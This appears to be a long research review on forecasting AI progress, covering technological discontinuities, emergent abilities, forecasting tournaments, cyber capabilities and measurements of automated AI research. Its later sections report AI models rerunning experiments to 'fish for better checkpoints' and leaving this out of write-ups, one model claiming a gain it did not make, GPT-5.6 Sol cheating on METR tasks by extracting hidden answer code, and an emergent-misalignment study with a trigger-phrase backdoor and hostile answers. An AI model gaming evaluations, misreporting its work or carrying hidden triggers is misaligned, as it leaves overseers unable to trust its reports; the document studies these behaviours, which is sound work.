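Growth equations describe what might happen once AI does most AI research. The record so far can help show whether abilities have already arrived abruptly and whether forecasters predicted them correctly. These are separate questions, because engineers can foresee a jump if they know what will trigger it, and steady progress can surprise anyone who expected it to slow down.

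### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, measures how often technologies have leapt ahead of their own past. The researchers collected likely examples, such as the cotton gin and the telegraph, and chose at least one metric for each. They then calculated how many years early each new data point came:

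$D = \frac{x_{new} - x_{last}}{v} - t$

Here $x_{last}$ is the previous data point, $v$ is the earlier rate of progress per year, and $t$ is the number of years between the two points. Suppose the previous point was 600 units five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. An invention that reaches 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate, so it comes 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

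AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. On average, 1.4 per cent of new data points qualified, and a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 1 per cent in any given decade. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies, counted 12 with big jumps and guessed that four would pass the stricter test, but warned that four may be too many.

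*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten events. The largest came from nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and by the time anyone understood that such a bomb was possible, building one was already worth an enormous effort.

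The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. This jump was much easier to predict. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it travels extremely fast. Grace points out that anyone who watched rockets improve could have worked out that the speed record would leap once rockets had enough range.

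Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes grow exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is already accelerating, a forecaster who extends an exponential could likewise see a jump that a better-chosen curve would not show.

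The *Great Eastern* also lost money for years, since nobody needed a ship that big. Of the 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring what people wanted from the product, only two had a jump that large, and neither jump reached a century. Six trends is a tiny sample, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a jump in one measurement means a jump in usefulness.

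Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had a jump worth more than ten years of progress. In an older page on general AI, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large discontinuity quite low and found the arguments that AI would be different unconvincing, though "not decisively so". But ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI, because a jump worth one year of progress would not register in this study and could still give attackers an ability that defenders thought they had another year to prepare for.

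### Emergent abilities

The evidence most often cited for jumps in AI itself comes from language models. Their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word, falls smoothly as the models get larger. But in 2022, researchers noticed that some skills seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored much better.

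Some of these abilities surprised experts. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google later scored well above chance with a similar design, simply by making the model about three times as large.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability

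$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^L$

The table works this out for answers of ten digits.

| Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 0.1% |
| 6 out of 10 | 0.6% |
| 7 out of 10 | 2.8% |
| 8 out of 10 | 10.7% |
| 9 out of 10 | 34.9% |
| 9.9 out of 10 | 90.4% |

The left-hand column rises steadily. The right-hand column barely changes for three rows, and then the model seems to learn arithmetic. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model that gets half the digits right has about a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, so a researcher would probably conclude that it cannot do the task.

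Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring methods, both strict. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

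The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, and found that on six of their tasks the loss improved while the score stayed flat. But they didn't think scoring was the whole explanation, and later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two large multiple-choice tests with continuous measures and still found a tipping point once a model's loss fell below a certain level.

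Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat average score can hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions. As models grew, their answers to hard questions got worse before they got better, while their answers to easy questions got better, then worse, then better again. These trends initially offset each other, which kept the overall score flat until answers to easy questions began improving again and the score rose sharply. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where the jump would come, which they could not have done from the overall score.

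The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from watching models during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models in five sizes, with ten copies of each size that started from different random values. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some copies of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten copies of each of the two largest sizes did, at different and apparently random points in training.

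Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to the right answer. It stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model. Strict scoring can't explain this jump, because the probability can rise by any amount. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

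These models were tiny by current standards, and repeating a sequence is much simpler than running a cyberattack. A broad skill may depend on hundreds of small ones that are each learned suddenly but at different times, in which case its overall progress could look smooth. Still, an evaluator who tested one of these models a little too early would have found no sign of what it was about to learn. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in larger models too, performance on a particular task more often than not followed no predictable law as the models grew, and that sudden breakthroughs were common.

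Strict scoring is also often the right way to judge danger. A program written to break into a bank either works or fails, and if it works, the bank is no better off because last year's model got nine tenths of it right. Partial credit can provide early warning of harm, but only to people who already know which task to watch.

### A steady trend that changed pace

Combining many tests smooths out the jumps in any one of them. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models from different years on a common scale, progress averaged 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling that the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration. Separate measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete suggest a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

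*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) calls the trend "steady rather than sudden" and concludes that institutions can plan for it. That is fair as long as the growth rate holds. The length of task AI can complete grows about elevenfold in two years if it doubles every seven months, but 64-fold if it doubles every four. An official who made a sensible two-year plan just before the doubling time shortened from seven months to four would have prepared for much less capable systems than the ones that arrived, even if no single model had made a sudden jump.

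Researchers disagree about what the bend in the trend means. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as separate waves that each level off. In its fit, the wave from basic training was already slowing by late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering started a new one. The paper predicts that progress will plateau unless another breakthrough follows, but progress has shown no sign of a plateau since the paper appeared in February 2026. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5. It reports that a single exponential fits its results poorly because scores grew slowly at first and then quickly.

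Waves of AI progress are hard to distinguish from accelerations while they are happening. In both cases, the pace depends on breakthroughs, and nobody knows when those will come, so periods of smooth progress are a less reliable guide to future progress than they seem.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and at first gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months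 ahead.

Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, several of their comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and benchmarks that easy can hide a jump.

The result applies to exploiting flaws that somebody has already found. The evidence is weaker for finding new ones. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 average, but Anthropic's programme also came with up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

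The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before. This scoring is again all-or-nothing, and the institute did not publish how far the model got on average. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doubts that the model broke from the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but thinks that the renewed ability to build larger models is itself a break.

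Seven months is very short by AI Impacts' standards, but it matters because software makers also work in months. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. In April, companies had some extra time for repairs only because the first company to build the model chose to hold it back.

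### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI reaching a milestone sooner than people expected. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

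It is hard to say how large a jump this was. AI Impacts' formula can't be applied, because AI had never proved a famous conjecture before and so there was no trend to compare against. An open problem is also an all-or-nothing test. From outside, a system that gets nine tenths of the way to a proof looks the same as one that has made no progress. Gradual improvement in mathematical ability could therefore produce this kind of burst.

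It still surprised people who follow AI closely. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By the time Patel wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. This is only one anecdote, but forecasters had been underestimating AI at mathematics for years.

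### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events that organisers could check. Some were experts in the subject of the question, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved.

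One of the questions was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three written tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
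| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but they all depended on language models improving quickly. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one mistake than four. That is more forgivable but also more worrying for a planner, because a single wrong assumption about the pace of AI would spoil every forecast that relied on it.

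An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that between 2021 and 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores. Machine-learning researchers became more accurate in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. They may have assumed that things usually change more slowly than enthusiasts claim, a rule that had served them well elsewhere.

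The rule would have helped with other questions in the 2022 tournament. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The forecasters overestimated progress in green industry while underestimating it in AI, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors.

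### Forecasts one year ahead

AI progress is much easier to predict one year ahead than three. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. The respondents were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

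| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
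| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmarks have a second starting value because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened. The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but respondents who knew about o3 were predicting a rise from 24 per cent rather than 2 per cent. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because benchmark scores often rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to climb, and these scores fell slightly short of that pattern.

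Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because publicizing a model's hacking ability could attract regulators' attention. This was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. Others thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend.

Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI calculates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even from the correct figure, that would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Public concern, by contrast, grew far less than respondents expected.

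The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings. Respondents gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings went up. They gave only 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that rating went up too. This was a mild failure, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. This rating could rise if a model helped an expert to invent a new kind of threat, or if it helped people with only basic training to create a known one. Many respondents correctly argued that the first was unlikely but did not anticipate the second.

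### Scores and their consequences

Every benchmark forecast in the survey came within a quarter of the actual result. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and the forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual level. Part of the difference is that most benchmark scores can't go above 100 per cent, whereas revenue has no such limit. Forecasters also had better information about benchmarks, because they could extend past scores and knew roughly what the next models would be able to do. They had less information about revenue, which depends on what millions of customers decide to buy, and about public concern, which depends on what else is in the news.

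In mathematics, too, people could predict a FrontierMath score to within a percentage point a year ahead, but they could not use that score to predict when AI would prove a famous conjecture. Cybench scores had been climbing for two years before Mythos Preview, but banks and hospitals could not tell from those scores when they would have to start repairing their software in days instead of months.

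This tendency has clear exceptions. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament got benchmark scores badly wrong, and so did a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the panel's round in November and December 2025, when the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. However, a comment on the post explains that the jump amounted to a few problems, because the set had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

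The panel's next forecasts of AI progress went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

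Their views on the larger consequences changed much less. Panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means the technology of a century, like electricity, and 10 means a change comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, the system would have to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

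Slow revision could be sensible, since a benchmark that rises faster than expected might be weak evidence about the rest of the economy, and forecasts for the century would be of little use if they changed after every new model. But it could also be why superforecasters misjudged the Olympiad. The panel's record so far doesn't show whether slow revision is sensible, because nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet.

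AI may also have caught up with human forecasters at forecasting sooner than they expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster thought AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting, by 2028, and the median expert thought it would by 2030. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI and superforecasters were probably already about level.

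Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* calls the test's design flawed and adds that AI has not matched the company's forecasters in its work for clients, admittedly a small sample. It also cites contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, where professionals had always beaten bots "by a large margin". That is now out of date, because Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie there between the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August.

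### What a good record does not cover

All of these results concern questions that somebody thought to ask. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and answering every one correctly would not show whether a forecaster could anticipate a harm missing from the list.

Even for events on the list, short-run accuracy has been a poor guide to who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurately people in the 2022 tournament answered questions with known answers against their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the best forecasters included both people who were very worried about the future and people who weren't.

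Two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, also did better than the typical individual in that tournament. They did well because many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, which rewarded forecasters for expecting no sudden change. Both methods fail when a pattern suddenly breaks, as with Taleb's turkey, which is fed every day until it is slaughtered.

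In a small pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When the organisers told both groups to assume that AI could already outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the answers nearly converged, at 20.5 and 18 per cent.

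Superforecasters and experts did not converge on what would happen to society. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and superforecasters gave each a median probability below 0.5 per cent, while experts gave each more than 18 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. The survey had only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little. But better measurement of AI ability would probably not have settled the argument, since the groups disagreed even about a scenario in which they knew how capable the AI was.

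Waiting would not settle it quickly either. Take one such event, to which a superforecaster gives 0.5 per cent and an expert 18 per cent, and suppose that an onlooker trusts them equally. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the superforecaster by a factor of

$\frac{1 - 0.005}{1 - 0.18} \approx 1.2$

which moves the onlooker from 50 per cent confidence in the superforecaster to about 55. If it does happen, the evidence favours the expert by a factor of 36. Years of calm would barely separate the two forecasters, and the one observation that could separate them quickly is the disaster itself.

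## What experiments show about automated research and unexpected behaviour

Researchers can learn something about how general AI might behave before any disaster happens by experimenting on current AI systems. They can give these systems a research project and see how far they get, which bears on how quickly capability could rise. They can also train a system on one narrow task and check what else about it has changed, which bears on whether developers can predict how their systems will turn out.

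### A method to rediscover

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently found. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its past mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper about it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

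Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only changes within the scope of the task. A more generous reading gives 35 per cent, but Sol's method made training much slower. Even the 15 per cent seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

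Both models also repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so picking the best of several runs makes a useless method look good. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The models understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

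The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, which made their task easier, but they still didn't fully solve it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without identifying the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad results, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

Epoch AI's comparison used only one technique, which is a small sample and a hard target. It compared the models with a human success, and nobody knows how many human teams looked for a similar improvement and found nothing. An AI company could also launch a hundred attempts at once. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding something good, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. But somebody would then have to identify the real discovery among many exaggerated reports, so honest reporting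 may matter as much as inventiveness for the speed of automated research.

Later models could succeed where Sol failed, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Repeating the test on each new generation could give outsiders some warning, as long as Epoch AI keeps finding good papers that the models haven't been exposed to.

### Two rejected papers

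Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had authors of those papers grade the results as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate budget for chips, and access to the open internet.

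The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, and people stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The same group gave a median 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. These AI researchers were too pessimistic about the engineering, but most correctly expected the research to fall short.

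The agents' work fell short mainly because of poor judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their budget for running costs. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer for an opinion. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

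The AI reviewer may be the part of the experiment most relevant to concerns about a sudden rise in capability. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI can judge research reliably before it can produce it, developers could use those judgements as a training signal, and research ability might then improve quickly. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate.

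The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and could compare its approach with their own. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. To check whether the software around the agent had caused the failures, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. They saw nearly all the same failures, although Sol spent its full $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving some unspent. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Independent researchers may therefore be testing weaker AI researchers than those the companies use internally.

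Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended work, but agents have also done poorly in other tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results don't show that a much more capable system would have the same weaknesses. Poor judgement about which experiment to run could fade gradually, or it could be unexpectedly absent, as were the engineering errors that nine out of eleven collaborators had expected.

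### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 tasks from staff records and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level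 instruction while people supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

A company can get this result from the same models that failed the controlled tests, because its staff choose to delegate what AI does well. They also break projects into pieces and judge which pieces are worth doing. If the agent in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had been working at Anthropic, somebody would have stopped it after five hours and told it to get better data. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can replace a research team, whereas Anthropic estimated how much of the team's work AI now does under direction.

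The rise may also look more sudden than the underlying improvement was. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so, as with strictly scored tests, many tasks that had been improving steadily could cross that threshold in the same few months. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work, measured in hours, in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people have to check what it does. Having Claude rate itself is also an obvious weakness. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

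### Measuring the speedup from inside

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, studying performance data on unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

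If this is right, capability has already begun to rise faster, even though no AI can yet run a research project alone. METR (2026) had warned of this possibility in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which it criticised for overlooking substantial acceleration that might come before full automation.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

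Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, draws a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a doubling of overall progress requires far more than a doubling of what researchers get done. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power. Let $m$ be the speedup in overall progress and $k$ the growth rate of computing power divided by the old growth rate of software efficiency. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve faster by a factor of

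$m + (m - 1)k$

With $m = 2$ and $k = 1$, that is 3. Software progress needs both labour and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two count equally, so a threefold speedup from labour alone takes $3^2$, or nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which rises to roughly ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. The table applies the same steps to the whole range of METR's estimates, with $k = 1$ and without adjusting for easy ideas running out.

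| Speedup in overall progress | Speedup needed in software | Increase needed in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

METR's evidence is consistent with an increase of 1.4 times, which a useful office tool might provide, or one of 23 times, which would transform a company. Cotra supports the high figures with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at about twelve times. But in its May review, METR gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Informal reports have the same problem.

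Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That requires each gain to lead to the next at least as easily as the one before did, and the evidence on returns to research effort is too close to the threshold to assume this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

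Controlled tests could help check these claims, but they are getting harder to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) shows one reason. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The people who wrote the tasks did not want this behaviour, and presumably the people who trained Sol didn't either. The estimate is 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and METR trusts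 none of these figures.

### Insecure code and hostile opinions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case of training with an unexpected result, which they noticed while working on another project and then studied deliberately. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the future of humanity.

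The researchers then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave people, dangerous suggestions for a bored user, and admiration for Nazis. Using selected questions exaggerates the rate, which was about 6 per cent on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

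The controls rule out the simplest explanations. A copy trained on secure code showed no such change, so extra training on code was not enough to cause it. Another copy trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved when the user in the examples asked for that code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This shows that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. A further copy, trained to go along with harmful requests, complied when someone asked for harm, whereas the model trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests but was hostile without being prompted.

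Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase. This version gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when they contained the phrase, but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

A survey before publication gave unusually direct evidence that experts had not foreseen the result. The team showed other researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real findings highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans. The result comes about as close as an experiment can to the unimagined events that Carpenter and colleagues describe, although researchers had long discussed the general idea that training might produce the wrong goals.

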